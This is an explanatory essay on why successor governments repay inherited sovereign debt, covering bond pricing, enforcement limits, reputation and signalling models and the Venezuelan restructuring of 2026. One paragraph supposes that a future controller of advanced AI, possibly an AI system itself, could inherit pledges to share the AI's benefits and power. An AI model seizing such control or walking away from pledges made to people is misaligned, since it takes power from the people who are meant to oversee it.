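# Why new governments honor debts they inherited, and whether a new controller of advanced AI would honor earlier pledges

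## The choice a new government faces over old debts

Sovereign debt is money that a state owes to its own citizens, to foreign investors and banks, or to other states. A government that takes power after a revolution, a war or a declaration of independence (a "successor") often inherits unpaid loans. Some successors refuse to pay these debts. Others pay, usually in part and usually because they want to borrow again. The new federal government of the United States took on the states' war debts in 1790, West Germany came to terms with its foreign creditors in 1953, and Russia settled with France over the Tsar's bonds in 1996–97. Such payments are puzzling because creditors have so little power to compel them.

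### Bonds and their prices

Governments borrow mostly by selling bonds. A bond is a promise to pay a fixed sum, its face value, on a set date, and usually to pay interest every year until then. Investors can trade a bond for as long as it exists, and its price depends on how much they expect the government to pay.

Tomz and Wright (2013), in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, give the simplest version of the relation. Take a bond that promises $1 in a year's time and pays no interest on the way. Let π be the probability that the government fails to pay anything, and r the interest a lender could earn elsewhere without risk. Competing lenders who care only about their average return will then pay a price q, where

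q = (1 − π) / (1 + r).

If r is 5 percent and nobody doubts the government, the bond sells for about 95 cents. If lenders see a 20 percent chance of default, it sells for about 76 cents. A government that receives 76 cents today and repays $1 next year pays 31 percent interest, which is the bond's yield, so a lower price means a higher yield. Lenders still expect to earn only 5 percent on average, because one time in five they get nothing, and the rest of the yield compensates them for that risk. Economists therefore infer a borrower's creditworthiness, meaning lenders' estimate of how likely it is to repay, from the interest rate it has to offer.

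The formula assumes that a default wipes out the whole debt. If lenders instead expect to recover half the money eventually, perhaps from a later government, the same bond sells for about 86 cents and the yield drops to 17 percent. The price today therefore depends partly on what lenders expect of future governments.

### Default, repudiation and settlement

A government defaults when it fails to pay a debt on its terms, though it may still admit that it owes the money. It repudiates the debt when it declares that it owes nothing. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, 2009) recounts a case in which an American appeals court relied on this difference. Costa Rica had stopped paying a syndicate of 39 banks in 1981, and one bank sued. In 1984 the court sided with Costa Rica, reasoning that the country had only deferred payment while it tried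 in good faith to renegotiate. The court reversed itself a year later, after the US Justice Department objected to letting a debtor change the terms on its own.

A successor government can honor an old debt by assumption, which means taking on another government's debt as its own. If the debt is already in default, it is usually resolved through a settlement, in which creditors agree to accept less than their full claim. The share they give up is called the haircut.

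Suppose a government sells a bond at its face value of $100 and later stops paying. The owner sells the bond to a speculator for $20. Five years later, a new government offers $50 to whoever holds the bond, and the speculator accepts. The haircut is 50 percent of face value, but the first owner recovered only $20 of the $100, while the speculator receives two and a half times what he paid, a return of about 20 percent a year. The government pays $50 regardless of who holds the bond. The haircut is larger if unpaid interest counts as part of the debt. With $25 of unpaid interest, creditors gave up $75 of a $125 claim, or 60 percent.

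The speculator's price of $20 depended on how likely investors thought a settlement was, how much they expected it to pay, and how long they expected to wait, so it can't be read as a 20 percent chance of repayment. Suppose they expected to wait five years and wanted a return of 10 percent a year. If they expected a settlement to pay $50, a certain payment of that size would have been worth about $31 to them at the time, and a price of $20 implies that they put the odds of a settlement near 64 percent. If they expected payment in full, the same price implies odds of about 32 percent.

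Venezuela, which defaulted in 2017, is a case in progress. By November 2025, with American warships off the coast, its most widely traded defaulted bonds cost more than 30 cents on the dollar. Investors were betting that a government without President Nicolás Maduro would quickly repay part of the debt to rejoin the world economy, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump’s Warships Trigger Rally in Defaulted Venezuelan Bonds* (2025). American forces captured Maduro on January 3, 2026. Octus' *Venezuela Sovereign Bonds Rise as Much as 10 Points to Low 40s* reports that one bond, due in 2031, rose from 17 cents a year earlier to 32 cents on the eve of the capture, then to between 40 and 42 cents at the next trading session, before bondholders had received any payment.

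The size of the debt was also in doubt. In January, BNN Bloomberg's *Venezuela debt rally belies complex creditor web, political quagmire* (2026) cited analysts who put it at $150 billion to $170 billion. In June, Euronews' *Venezuela plans biggest debt restructuring ever* (2026) reported that the interim government under Delcy Rodríguez planned to acknowledge $240 billion. A larger total probably leaves less for each creditor. That same week, the bonds due in 2027 fell below 50 cents on the dollar for the first time since April 10, according to Diario Primicia's *Bonos de Venezuela caen a su nivel más bajo en dos meses* (2026), though other news may have moved them too. In November the government counted $237.5 billion, which analysts thought exaggerated, according to Rocha's *Venezuela outlines debt load ahead of restructuring* (2026). By early December Rodríguez was promising parliament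 a "friendly" agreement with creditors and ruling out a sale of national assets to pay for it, according to Infobae's *Venezuela busca un acuerdo con sus acreedores para reestructurar su deuda externa* (2026).

### Why creditors can seldom force a state to pay

When a company stops paying its debts, its creditors can ask a court to seize its property or, as a last resort, close it down and sell what is left. This fails against a state because most of its property is inside its own borders, where foreign judges cannot reach it. Sovereign immunity, the doctrine that shields states from each other's courts, also protects much of what it keeps abroad.

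Through the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, sovereign immunity prevented creditors from suing a foreign state without its consent. Their main remedy was to ask their own government to apply pressure. The United States narrowed this immunity by statute in 1976, and Britain did so in 1978. Private parties can now sue foreign governments over commercial dealings, and courts count the sale of bonds as commercial. A creditor with a defaulted bond can therefore usually win a judgment.

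Collecting on the judgment is harder. A foreign central bank's reserves are typically immune from seizure, and governments can move assets to places where the law protects them, such as the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, creditors had filed almost 140 lawsuits by late 2004, and one of them won a judgment for $725 million. Creditors then tried to seize diplomatic buildings, the postal service's American bank accounts and $105 million of central bank reserves in New York. Panizza and colleagues report that the courts turned down all of these requests.

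Some creditors have used foreign courts to force governments to pay. The investment fund Elliott Associates bought Peruvian debt at a large discount, won a judgment in New York in 2000, and then persuaded a Brussels court to block Peru's interest payments to its other bondholders. To avoid defaulting on those bonds, Peru settled for about $56 million. Panama had earlier paid the same fund $71 million because Elliott's court orders threatened a large privatization and a new bond issue. Later, American courts barred Argentina from paying its other bondholders until it had paid the holdouts, and Argentina settled in 2016. *Sovereign Defaults in Court*, a study of creditor lawsuits in the United States and Britain, concludes that foreign courts can now impose a financial embargo on a government and that sovereign debt is becoming more enforceable.

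This is a real change, but a government with no wish to use foreign markets has much less to fear from such orders. The creditors in these cases obstructed payments, sales and borrowing that the government wanted to carry out abroad. None of them got its money by selling off a state's property.

States also have no bankruptcy court, so a state has no legal way to cancel a debt unless its creditors agree (Buchheit and Gulati 2009, *Responsible Sovereign Lending and Borrowing*). Since the creditors cannot force payment either, a bond may stay unpaid for decades until a later government decides to settle it.

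### Owing, being able to pay, and gaining by it

Under international law, a state's debts generally survive a change of government. An arbitrator stated the rule in 1923: "though the government changes, the nation remains" (quoted in Cheng 2007, *Renegotiating the Odious Debt Doctrine*). The law is unsettled when the state itself is new, as after a breakup. But the rule is not enough to predict who will pay, since it covers both governments that honored old debts and governments that refused them. In 2015, an independent expert reporting to the United Nations concluded that states that pay have not necessarily done so from a sense of legal duty, and that concern for reputation and creditworthiness has been central.

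People arguing over inherited debt tend to mix up three questions: whether the new government owes the money, whether it can pay, and whether it would gain by paying.

People have argued since antiquity over whether a new government owes its predecessor's debts. Aristotle noted that when a democracy replaced a despot, some citizens refused to meet existing contracts because the despot, not the state, had made them. Modern lawyers discuss similar arguments under the name "odious debt". Whatever the right answer, it doesn't settle whether a government will pay. After an American-led invasion overthrew the dictator Saddam Hussein, Iraq's new government inherited roughly $130 billion of debts from his time in power. The time limit for suing over most of these claims had long expired. Buchheit and Gulati note that Iraq recognized and settled them anyway, without trying to sort out the ones that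 no longer posed a legal threat.

Ability to pay matters because a state that has run out of money needs debt reduction, whatever its intentions. *Sovereign Debt; A Survey of Some Theoretical and Policy Issues* distinguishes this problem from unwillingness to pay, where the outcome depends on the penalties for refusing. The distinction is blurry because nearly any government could pay a bit more by taxing harder or spending less, and "cannot pay" often means that citizens would not accept those measures. Still, some limits are physical. Venezuelan oil output peaked above 3.7 million barrels a day in 1970 and later fell below 1 million, and a government's willingness to pay bondholders cannot restore the lost output.

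The remaining reason to repay is gain. *Sovereign Debt Puzzles* (Bolton, Gulati and Panizza, 2022) summarizes the standard economic account, in which a state repays only if default would cost it more than the debt is worth. This account can also explain partial payment. Suppose a successor has inherited a debt of $100 million, and refusing to pay anything would cost it $30 million in more expensive loans and lost trade. It has no reason to pay in full, but it has good reason to accept a settlement at $25 million, and creditors who otherwise expect nothing have good reason to offer one. The paper is critical of the standard account, partly because nobody has established what the cost of default consists of.

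It is especially hard to estimate what a new government would lose by refusing to pay inherited debts. It did not borrow the money and can blame those who did, so lenders might see its refusal as a rejection of the old regime or as a sign that the new one won't repay its own debts. The law does little to explain the choice, because much the same rule applies to governments that pay and those that refuse. An empty treasury can explain why a government fails to pay, but not why another chose to pay when it could safely have refused. If there is a general explanation for why new governments honor old debts, it is probably what they stand to gain.

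### When is payment voluntary?

A payment is voluntary to the extent that the government could have kept refusing and endured the consequences, but paid because it hoped to gain something. Peru's settlement in 2000 was not very voluntary, because a court order was in force and a deadline was days or weeks away. Iraq's was more voluntary, at least as far as courts were concerned.

Courts are only one source of pressure. Buchheit and Gulati describe diplomatic persuasion, backed by the threat of less lending from other governments, as the main way states hold each other to their debts. Gelpern and Panizza (2022) argue in *Enough Potential Repudiation* that economists have paid too much attention to immunity and too little to political, economic and military power between states. Iraq was settling its debts just after a foreign occupation. Venezuela's interim government took office after a foreign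 power had removed the president, and at the start of 2026 American sanctions were so broad that even meeting with creditors might have breached them. Investors told BNN Bloomberg that the American government also wanted a deal, because American oil companies would not invest without one. If Venezuela does pay, it will be hard to tell how much of that decision was voluntary.

Voluntary payment can be roughly distinguished from coerced payment by whether the pressure takes away something the government already has. A lender who declines to make a new loan takes nothing away, while a creditor who blocks the government's payments does. Linkage, in which other states make recognition, aid or membership of an organization conditional on payment, can fall on either side. For example, lifting sanctions looks like a reward to the state that imposed them and like the end of a punishment to the state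 that suffered them. "Voluntary" is therefore a matter of degree, and the most informative cases are those in which a successor could have borne the consequences of refusing but paid anyway.

The people who borrow in a state's name are often not the people who have to repay, and promises about advanced AI could likewise fall to someone other than those who made them. Before such AI exists, a company or government may pledge to share its benefits or the power that comes with it. By the time this sharing pledge falls due, the controller, meaning whoever decides what the AI does, may be a different government, a rival company, a small group or an AI system. That controller would very likely be able to keep the pledge, but it is unclear what, if anything, it would gain by doing so.

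## The model in which paying an old debt shows that the new government is reliable

If creditors can seldom force a state to pay, the simplest reason for it to pay anyway is that it will want another loan. *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) bases its account of lending to governments on this reason. Eaton and Gersovitz also published a formal model that year, and much later work on sovereign debt starts from it. The account works well for a government that took out the loan itself. To explain why a government would pay a loan that its predecessor defaulted on, economists had to add to the account lenders' doubts about what kind of government they are dealing with.

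### Repaying in order to borrow again

Suppose a country's income depends on its harvests, so it borrows to buy food in a bad year and repays the loan in a good one. The government is tempted to default in the good year, when it could keep the money it owes. It repays because another bad harvest will come, and lenders would then turn it away if it had defaulted. For most of their argument, Eaton and Gersovitz assume that lenders would turn it away forever.

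Lenders can work out how much they can safely lend such a country. Suppose access to loans is worth $10 million a year to the government, and it values money a year from now at 90 percent of money today. All its future years of access are then worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + …, or $90 million. The government will repay anything up to that sum and default on anything above it, so lenders cap its debt there. Charging more interest on larger debts wouldn't help, because a borrower that intends to default won't pay the interest either.

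The ceiling on borrowing depends on how badly the country needs credit. When swings in income are predictable, a country with larger swings can borrow more, since it would suffer more without loans. Lenders will lend nothing to a country that plans to borrow for a few years and then stop for good, because it will have no reason to repay when the money falls due. A fast-growing country that will soon stop needing loans has a milder form of the same problem.

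*Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt* (Cole, Dow and English, 1989) points to two facts that this theory does not explain. First, defaulters usually do pay part of their old debts eventually, often just before they get new loans. Under the theory they never would, because paying gains them nothing once lenders have excluded them permanently. Second, exclusion has lasted anywhere from a few years to several decades. The theory implies a minimum length, since too short an exclusion would not deter default, but it is consistent with any length above that.

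In the Eaton-Gersovitz model, lenders already know exactly what the borrower is like, so they learn nothing from a default. They refuse new loans only to carry out the threat that was meant to deter it. Cole and colleagues' more basic objection was that it is strange for lenders to treat a borrower differently because of a history that reveals nothing about it. This is even stranger when the borrower is a new government and an earlier government defaulted.

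Assuming that a revolution erases a borrower's past record would not fully repair the theory. Some borrowers, such as the American states that defaulted in the 1840s, regained their credit within about a decade under much the same sort of government. And if a revolution did erase that record, the new government would have no reason to pay anything on the old debt.

### Patient and short-sighted governments

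Cole and colleagues suppose instead that two kinds of government alternate at random. Both care about their citizens' welfare, but only while they hold power. A "stable" government is patient because it will probably still be in office next year. An "unstable" one probably won't be, so it is short-sighted. If a government certain to stay in office would value next year's welfare at 95 percent of this year's, then one with a 95 percent chance of surviving the year values it at about 90 percent, and one with a 32 percent chance values it at about 30 percent.

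Lenders can see whether a country has defaulted, but not which type of government it has or when one type has replaced the other. A government's "type" stands for the character of whoever makes its decisions, and that character can change even when the same people stay in office.

Each period, the government borrows from competing banks, invests the money, collects the output and decides whether to repay. A government that means to repay borrows only until the last dollar invested earns just enough to cover the interest. A government that means to default borrows as much as it can without making the banks suspicious, and its citizens keep everything the investment produces. Cole and colleagues focus on conditions under which patient governments repay and short-sighted ones default.

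The model's order of events leaves out a short-sighted new government that repays its predecessor's loan on time in order to get a bigger one and default on that. In the model, a government never turns short-sighted between taking a loan and the day it falls due, so the only debts an honest successor has to settle before it can borrow again are those already in default. The paper notes that this assumption is for convenience and avoids having to consider the short-sighted newcomer. Repaying an inherited loan that is not in default is therefore weaker evidence of a new government's honesty than it looks.

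The model also assumes that lenders can't see when the government changes, which is a poor fit for revolutions, where the change is obvious to everyone. Cole and colleagues concede that real lenders often know more than those in the model. I expect this knowledge to change lenders' initial estimate of the new government's reliability, but not to settle the question. Lenders who know that the defaulter has gone still don't know whether its replacement is any more reliable, and the upheaval may itself suggest that governments in that country don't last.

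### Waiting for a reputation to heal, or buying it back

Suppose that a country with a patient government has a 90 percent chance of having a patient one next year, and that a country with a short-sighted government has a 20 percent chance. When a country defaults, lenders conclude that its government was short-sighted, so for the following year they put the odds of a patient government at 20 percent. If nothing else happens, the odds a year later are

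0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 34 percent.

The odds that the government is patient rise to 44 percent, then 51 percent, and gradually approach 67 percent. At some point they are good enough for banks to lend again, at a high interest rate. If the country repays that first loan, the banks know that they dealt with a patient government, and the rate falls. In this version of the model, the country's reputation recovers over time without anyone paying the old debt.

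But suppose a patient government comes to power in the second year of the exclusion. Lenders take it for its predecessor, and it is willing to pay a sum S on the defaulted loan to correct their mistake. If S is more than a short-sighted government would ever pay, only a reliable government will pay it. The payment therefore signals that the government is reliable, and banks lend again in the next period.

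Once lenders expect every patient government to pay, waiting no longer helps, because lenders conclude that a country that has not paid still has a short-sighted government, however long ago it defaulted. Exclusion then ends when a patient government happens to take office. If the chance of that is 20 percent each year, a fifth of exclusions would end at the first opportunity and about a tenth would continue after ten. The same mechanism explains both the uneven length of exclusions and the partial payments.

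The signal must require a sacrifice now and bring its reward later, because only a patient government will make that trade. Cole and colleagues suggest that an austerity program or heavy investment at home might send the same signal as repaying old creditors. Repaying creditors also makes borrowing cheaper for everyone, because banks charge less interest on a loan if they expect a later government to repay part of it after a default.

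### How large the payment must be

Three limits on S decide whether the signal works. They are easiest to see with numbers, and with the simplification that a dollar is worth the same to citizens in rich years and poor ones. Let

- F = 100 be what the country gains by taking the largest loan it can get and defaulting on it,
- c = 40 be what it gains in each period in which it borrows and repays,
- p = 0.9 be the weight that a patient government puts on the next period,
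- m = 0.3 be the weight that a short-sighted (or myopic) government puts on it.

All sums are in millions of dollars. With these numbers, a short-sighted government prefers to default because it gets 100 immediately, whereas the discounted value of honest borrowing is 40 / (1 − 0.3), or about 57.

The payment must be too expensive for a short-sighted government to fake. Such a government could pay S now, borrow the maximum in the next period and default again. That would bring in 100, which it values today at only 30. So S must be at least

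S₁ = mF = 30.

The payment must also keep the patient government honest after it has paid. Patience alone does not guarantee this. A patient government could borrow the maximum, default, buy back its good name for S in the next period, and then start again. The cycle is worth (F − pS) / (1 − p²) to it, and honest borrowing is worth c / (1 − p). Honesty wins if S is at least

S₂ = [F − (1 + p)c] / p = (100 − 76) / 0.9 ≈ 27.

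With a payment of 30, honest borrowing is worth 400 and the cycle is worth about 384, so the patient government stays honest by a fairly thin margin.

Finally, the payment must be worth making. A patient government that pays S gives up that sum today and gains c in every later period, so it will pay no more than

S₃ = pc / (1 − p) = 9c = 360.

A payment works if it lies between the larger of S₁ and S₂ at the bottom and S₃ at the top. Here that means anything from 30 to 360. The picture changes as the country's use for credit shrinks:

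| Gain from honest borrowing, c | S₁ | S₂ | S₃ | Payments that meet all three limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 30 | 27 | 360 | 30 to 360 |
| 30 | 30 | 48 | 270 | 48 to 270 |
| 10 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 90 only |
| 5 | 30 | 101 | 45 | none |

If c is below 10, no payment on the old debt, however large, will persuade banks to lend. At c = 5, a patient government would pay up to 45 for the chance to borrow honestly for the rest of its time in power. But all that honest borrowing is worth only 50 to it, while a single default is worth 100. Banks can work this out too, so they would not lend even to a government they knew to be patient, and paying the old debt would not change that. In general, the signal can work only if c is at least (1 − p)F, meaning that honest borrowing for the rest of the government's time in power is worth at least as much to it as one default.

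I think the model's most useful point about which successors will pay is that a new government needs more than good character. It must also want credit strongly enough, and for long enough, that lenders can rely on that desire. A state that can finance itself, from oil for example, may be reliable and still have no reason to settle the old debt.

Citizens feel the loss of a dollar more when they are poor, and the original model includes this effect. The effect lowers both S₁ and S₃ because any given payment hurts more.

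### Why governments pay only part

Under the argument so far, any payment between 30 and 360 could become the going rate. If lenders insisted on 200, a patient government would pay it. Cole and colleagues narrow the range with a version of the "intuitive criterion", a game-theory rule about what people should conclude from an unexpected move.

Suppose that lenders expect 200 and a new government offers 35. Fully restored credit is worth only 30 to a short-sighted government, so it could not gain from making this offer. The offer must therefore come from a patient government, and lenders should accept it. The same reasoning rules out any demand above 30. The payment falls to the smallest sum that a short-sighted government would not match, because that is enough to show that the new government is patient. If the defaulted loan was 100, creditors take a haircut of 70 percent.

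The sum a new government must pay to show that it is reliable depends on how tempting it would be to default again, not on how long the old debt has gone unpaid, so it does not grow as interest accumulates. Honduras is an example, though Cole and colleagues do not use it to make this point. It defaulted on £5.4 million of bonds in the early 1870s and settled in 1926, when its creditors' claims had grown to more than £30 million. It agreed to pay £1.2 million over thirty years, which was 22 percent of the original loans and 4 percent of the claim.

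The size of the payment also depends on how short-sighted the bad governments are. A token sum is enough to distinguish a good government from them if they care almost nothing about next year, but the payment approaches the size of the largest loan if they are nearly as patient as the good ones.

This weakens the signal when bad governments are very impatient. If m were 0.1, a payment of 10 would be enough to prove patience. But a patient government would then do better by defaulting and paying 10 over and over, which would be worth about 479 to it, than by staying honest, which would be worth 400. The same thing happens in the table at c = 30, where S₂ is larger than S₁. A payment of 30 would show, as Cole and colleagues put it, that "the government is good, but not that it will not default". A payment of 48 would show both, but lenders can't insist on 48 when 30 already proves patience.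 Cole and colleagues think that lenders then make a government wait after a default before lending to it again. At c = 30, three periods of exclusion after each default would be enough to keep a patient government honest, ignoring the extra interest it would pay when it borrowed again.

The argument for the smallest payment depends on the strong assumption that lenders care only about which kind of government they face. Suppose they also took a low offer as a sign that the government was planning to default. The government would then expect no further loans and, with nothing to lose, would default on any loan it got. The lenders' suspicion would be self-fulfilling, and they could hold out for more. The authors find this implausible, partly because the two sides can talk during a settlement. I find it more convincing that successors will pay something than that they will pay as little as possible.

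### How well the model fits the record

Cole and colleagues compared the model with defaults in North and Latin America. The Latin American states that defaulted in the 1820s, soon after independence from Spain, all had to settle with their old bondholders before they could borrow abroad again. Peru stopped paying in 1826, settled in 1849 and raised £3 million in 1853. Honduras settled in 1926 and got a new loan two years later. *Default, Settlement, and Signalling* (Cole, Dow and English 1994), the version of the work published in a journal in 1995, also finds that defaulters returned to the loan markets soon after settling, though how long they had been excluded varied widely.

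Some cases do not fit the model well. Costa Rica settled its old debt in 1885 and serviced its new bonds for ten years without issuing any others, then defaulted twice more. It borrowed again in 1911, after agreeing that the lenders' representative could collect its customs duties if it defaulted. Cole and colleagues think this guarantee persuaded the lenders, rather than the payment of old debts. Most Latin American countries defaulted again in the Depression of the 1930s, and their settlements in the 1940s and 1950s do not seem to have reopened private markets to them. These countries may have needed private loans less, because the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the American government had begun to lend. But Cole and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to explain why they settled at all.

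Even the cases that fit the model, in which a government settled an old debt and then received new loans, are limited evidence that payment revealed the government's character. The same sequence would occur if old creditors had blocked new loans until they got some money.

Real payments are also more complicated than S. A poor country may lack the foreign currency to pay a convincing sum at once, so it may have to prove itself over several years. A short-sighted government with plentiful exports could raise a given sum more easily than a patient one without them, so lenders should require larger payments from some countries than from others. The model also assumes that losing access to loans hurts. The economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff deny this, arguing that a defaulter could buy insurance abroad instead. Cole and colleagues assume that no such insurance is for sale.

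### Reputation without a settlement

Later economists kept the assumption that a government's type is hidden from lenders, but changed what reveals it. In *Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2018), a country regains its reputation without paying anything on its old debts. Power passes back and forth between an honest government, which cannot default, and an opportunistic one, which can default at any time, and lenders cannot see when this happens. An opportunistic government borrows just as an honest one would until, at an unpredictable moment, it defaults on its whole debt.

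Lenders then know that the government is opportunistic. They will still buy its bonds immediately, but at a low price. With each year without a default, they grow more confident that an honest government has taken over, so the country can borrow more and at lower interest. After a certain number of years they have no doubt left, and Amador and Phelan say that the country has "graduated". The model fits some facts that older models explain poorly, such as why some countries default repeatedly and why recent defaulters pay high interest even when they owe little.

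Honest successors still bear a cost here. An opportunistic government always receives more from lenders than it pays them, and defaults once that is no longer possible. Since lenders break even on average, its gain must come from the honest governments that take over before a default. They inherit a debt that is not in default and pay it down, whereas in the Cole model an honest successor chooses to pay on a debt already in default.

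Amador and Phelan's model explains less about why successors pay, because it assumes that an honest government repays. In the model, a default also cancels all debt, so a new government has no old debt to settle. But the model does show that a settlement isn't strictly necessary. If lenders will learn about a new government by watching it, and will lend a little in the meantime, the government can build a reputation from nothing. The main reason to pay for a settlement is then that it builds a reputation faster.

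Amador and Phelan (2021), in *Reputation and Partial Default*, bring haircuts into the picture. Here, bad luck sometimes forces even an honest government to cut its debts, though never to zero. An opportunistic government can hide among the unlucky by making a partial cut of its own, so lenders have to ask how often each kind makes a cut of that size. Suppose that they were 80 percent sure of a government's honesty, that honest governments have to make a certain cut 2 percent of the time, and that opportunistic ones choose it 4 percent of the time. After the cut, the lenders' confidence is

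(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.04) = 67 percent.

If opportunistic governments chose a deeper cut 16 percent of the time and honest ones still chose it 2 percent of the time, confidence that the government is honest would drop to 33 percent after that cut.

Larger haircuts must damage a government's reputation more, or no opportunistic government would choose a small one. The benefit of owing less has to balance the cost of paying more interest afterwards. In the Cole model a payment either proves reliability or fails to, but here reputation depends on the exact size of the haircut, which gives a government a reason to offer creditors more than the minimum.

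### Reputations that governments lose before they default

In *Sovereign Default and Government Reputation* (Fourakis, 2025), lenders learn about a government from how much it borrows, whether it defaults, and what it offers and accepts in a settlement. The "responsible" government is more patient than the irresponsible one and finds default more painful. Fourakis set the model's parameters to match Argentina's experience since 1993 and evidence on settlements from other countries.

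A default barely changes lenders' beliefs about the government. On average, they put the chance that it is responsible at 2.28 percent just before a default and 2.31 percent just after. They lose confidence earlier, when an irresponsible government stops imitating a responsible one. Such a government often limits its borrowing while debts are low. As debts mount, restraint stops being worthwhile, and it borrows heavily for several years. Responsible governments distinguish themselves by borrowing about a quarter less than they would if lenders could see their character directly.

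Lenders do learn something about whether a government is responsible from its settlement. Responsible governments tend to make better offers, because they are more eager to leave default, and they accept 98.8 percent of creditors' offers, against 86.9 percent for irresponsible governments. But an irresponsible government also sometimes makes a good offer, because a better reputation lets it sell new bonds at a higher price. A generous settlement therefore makes lenders more confident that a government is responsible but doesn't prove it, whereas a payment of S in the Cole model would.

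Fourakis also calculates that the reputation a government gains by continuing to pay in a crisis is worth about 0.06 percent of one period's consumption, while the payments themselves cost just over 6 percent. If that is right, reputation can hardly be what keeps a government paying on the brink of default. The gain is so small because such governments already have bad reputations and owe too much to make much use of good ones. A good reputation is worth far more to a country with low debts and room to borrow, in some circumstances as much as 2 percent of consumption forever. A successor that can settle its inherited debts at a steep haircut, and wants to borrow afterwards, is much closer to that position.

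## Rival explanations: penalties, bargains, domestic creditors and a clean slate

A country that defaults need not suffer from losing its credit if it can still save or buy insurance abroad. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, conclude that lending to small countries must rest on direct sanctions rather than a reputation for repayment.

### Defaulting and buying insurance instead

Suppose a country's harvest is equally likely to be good or bad each year. Under its arrangement with foreign lenders, it pays them $25 million after a good harvest and receives $15 million after a bad one. The lenders gain an average of $5 million a year, a 5 percent return on a debt of $100 million.

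One year, after a good harvest, the country defaults and hands the $25 million to a foreign insurer. In return, the insurer promises $40 million next year if the harvest is bad and $12.5 million if it is good. The average payout is $26.25 million, which is the country's own money plus 5 percent, so the insurer breaks even.

If the next harvest is bad, the country collects $40 million. It spends $15 million on food, as much as its lenders would have provided, and renews the insurance with the other $25 million. If the harvest is good, it collects $12.5 million and adds $12.5 million of its own to renew. Honoring the debt would have cost it $25 million that year. Defaulting therefore never leaves the country worse off, and leaves it $12.5 million richer after every later good harvest. Since it pays for its insurance in advance, it never needs to borrow again, so the lenders' threat to cut it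 off doesn't deter it from defaulting.

Lenders who foresee this could set a lower limit on the debt, but the country would do the same thing on reaching that limit. Aguiar and Amador (2013) explain in *Sovereign Debt* that the argument works for any limit above zero, so reputation alone supports no lending.

In Bulow and Rogoff's view, states repay mainly because creditors can cause them trouble through courts and friendly legislators. A defaulter has to ship its goods by roundabout routes to avoid seizure and loses the short-term credit that exporters and importers rely on. Bulow and Rogoff's *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (1989) cites Peruvian officials who estimated that evading such measures after a total default would cost 10 to 15 percent of the value of trade.

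A successor inherits this exposure along with the debt, no matter who borrowed the money or how honest the new rulers are. On this explanation, we should expect it to pay if it trades heavily with its creditors' countries, even if it never wants another loan, and to refuse if it has cut itself off from them.

Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi (2014), in *Sovereign Default, Domestic Banks, and Financial Institutions*, object that creditors rarely impose sanctions. Bulow and Rogoff expect sanctions to be rare, because both sides do better if they strike a deal than if creditors carry out the threat. This makes the theory hard to test, since an effective threat and an empty one would both leave few sanctions on record.

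### Unsafe savings and a bad name that spreads

The insurance scheme works only if the insurer keeps its word. In the example, if the insurer could break its contract and keep the $25 million, the country would have no substitute for its lenders. *The Role of Institutions in Reputation Models of Sovereign Debt* (Kehoe and Cole, 1994) shows that if bankers must honor their contracts with governments, a government gains only temporarily from good relations with them, and reputation supports no borrowing. Reputation can support a large debt if bankers can default too, because the gains then last.

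Courts can hold the insurer to its promise, but the unpaid creditors can ask the same courts to seize the payout. Aguiar and Amador call this the straightforward answer to Bulow and Rogoff's critique, but it relies on legal penalties, so much of the critique still holds. It is also incomplete, because governments can keep some assets where creditors can't reach them.

Another answer is that default can damage a government's other relationships, even if its savings abroad remain safe. Kehoe and Cole (1996), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, point out that Bulow and Rogoff's result needs two conditions: the government can earn the market return on savings abroad regardless of its past conduct, and its debt is the only relationship at stake. But governments also make promises to foreign companies, trading partners and allies. If these outsiders are unsure how honest a government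 is, a default on bonds may change how they treat it. In the example, default gains the country an average of $6.25 million a year. If it also drove away foreign mining companies whose business was worth $8 million a year, the country would do better to pay. Kehoe and Cole (1991), in *Reputation With Multiple Relationships*, find that reputation alone can support large debts when a government has several such relationships.

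This matters for successors that do not need loans. An oil-rich government may still need foreign companies to drill its wells, and those companies will want to know whether it keeps agreements. The government could have a reason to settle with old bondholders if the companies see its treatment of bondholders as a guide to how it would treat them. They might not if they think refusing a fallen regime's debts is a special case.

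Successive governments must also keep the insurance scheme going. After a bad harvest, the government has $40 million and must set aside $25 million. A government that expects to lose power soon would rather spend it all than leave money to its rivals. Amador (2004), in *A Political Model Sovereign Debt Repayment*, argues that political uncertainty therefore makes it hard for a country to save after a default, so it still needs to borrow and has a reason to repay. Political insecurity helps sustain repayment in Amador's model, whereas in the signaling model a government that expects to fall soon is the unreliable kind.

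These replies show that reputation can support debt in principle. But Bolton and colleagues report that when economists put realistic numbers into models based on reputation alone, the amount of debt that governments would repay is close to zero, because swings in consumption do fairly little harm on average. Modelers usually fix this by assuming that default also reduces a country's output, often without explaining why it should.

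### Payment as the price of something else

In the simplest version of the penalty theory, creditors can collect up to the full cost of the damage they threaten. Bulow and Rogoff think they often have to settle for less, because the debtor can bargain. In their model, a country has goods waiting in port, and its banks can seize part of any shipment it makes without an agreement. The two sides take turns proposing how to divide the proceeds. Delay hurts both of them, since the goods spoil and each would rather have its money sooner. When offers follow each other quickly, the banks' share of export revenue is the smallest of three numbers:

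q = min [ (γ + δ) / (2γ + δ + r), (P − 1) / P, β ].

Here γ is the rate at which stored goods spoil, δ is the country's impatience, and r is the interest rate, which measures the banks' impatience. P is the value abroad of goods worth 1 at home, and β is the share of revenue the country would lose by shipping without a deal.

If γ is 5 percent, δ is 10 percent, r is 5 percent and P is 2, the first number is 60 percent and the second is 50 percent. If shipping without a deal would cost the country 12 percent of its revenue, the banks would get 12 percent, because the country would rather take that loss than pay more. If the banks could destroy 80 percent of the revenue, they would get 50 percent, because the country would rather consume the goods itself than pay more than that. If the goods were worth four times as much abroad as at home, the banks would get 60 percent, and a harsher threat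 would not get them more. If the interest rate then rose to 10 percent, the banks would be less patient and would settle for 50 percent.

The size of the debt doesn't appear in the formula. Once the debt exceeds what creditors can get by bargaining, adding unpaid interest to it doesn't change what they receive. The signaling model has the same implication, for a different reason.

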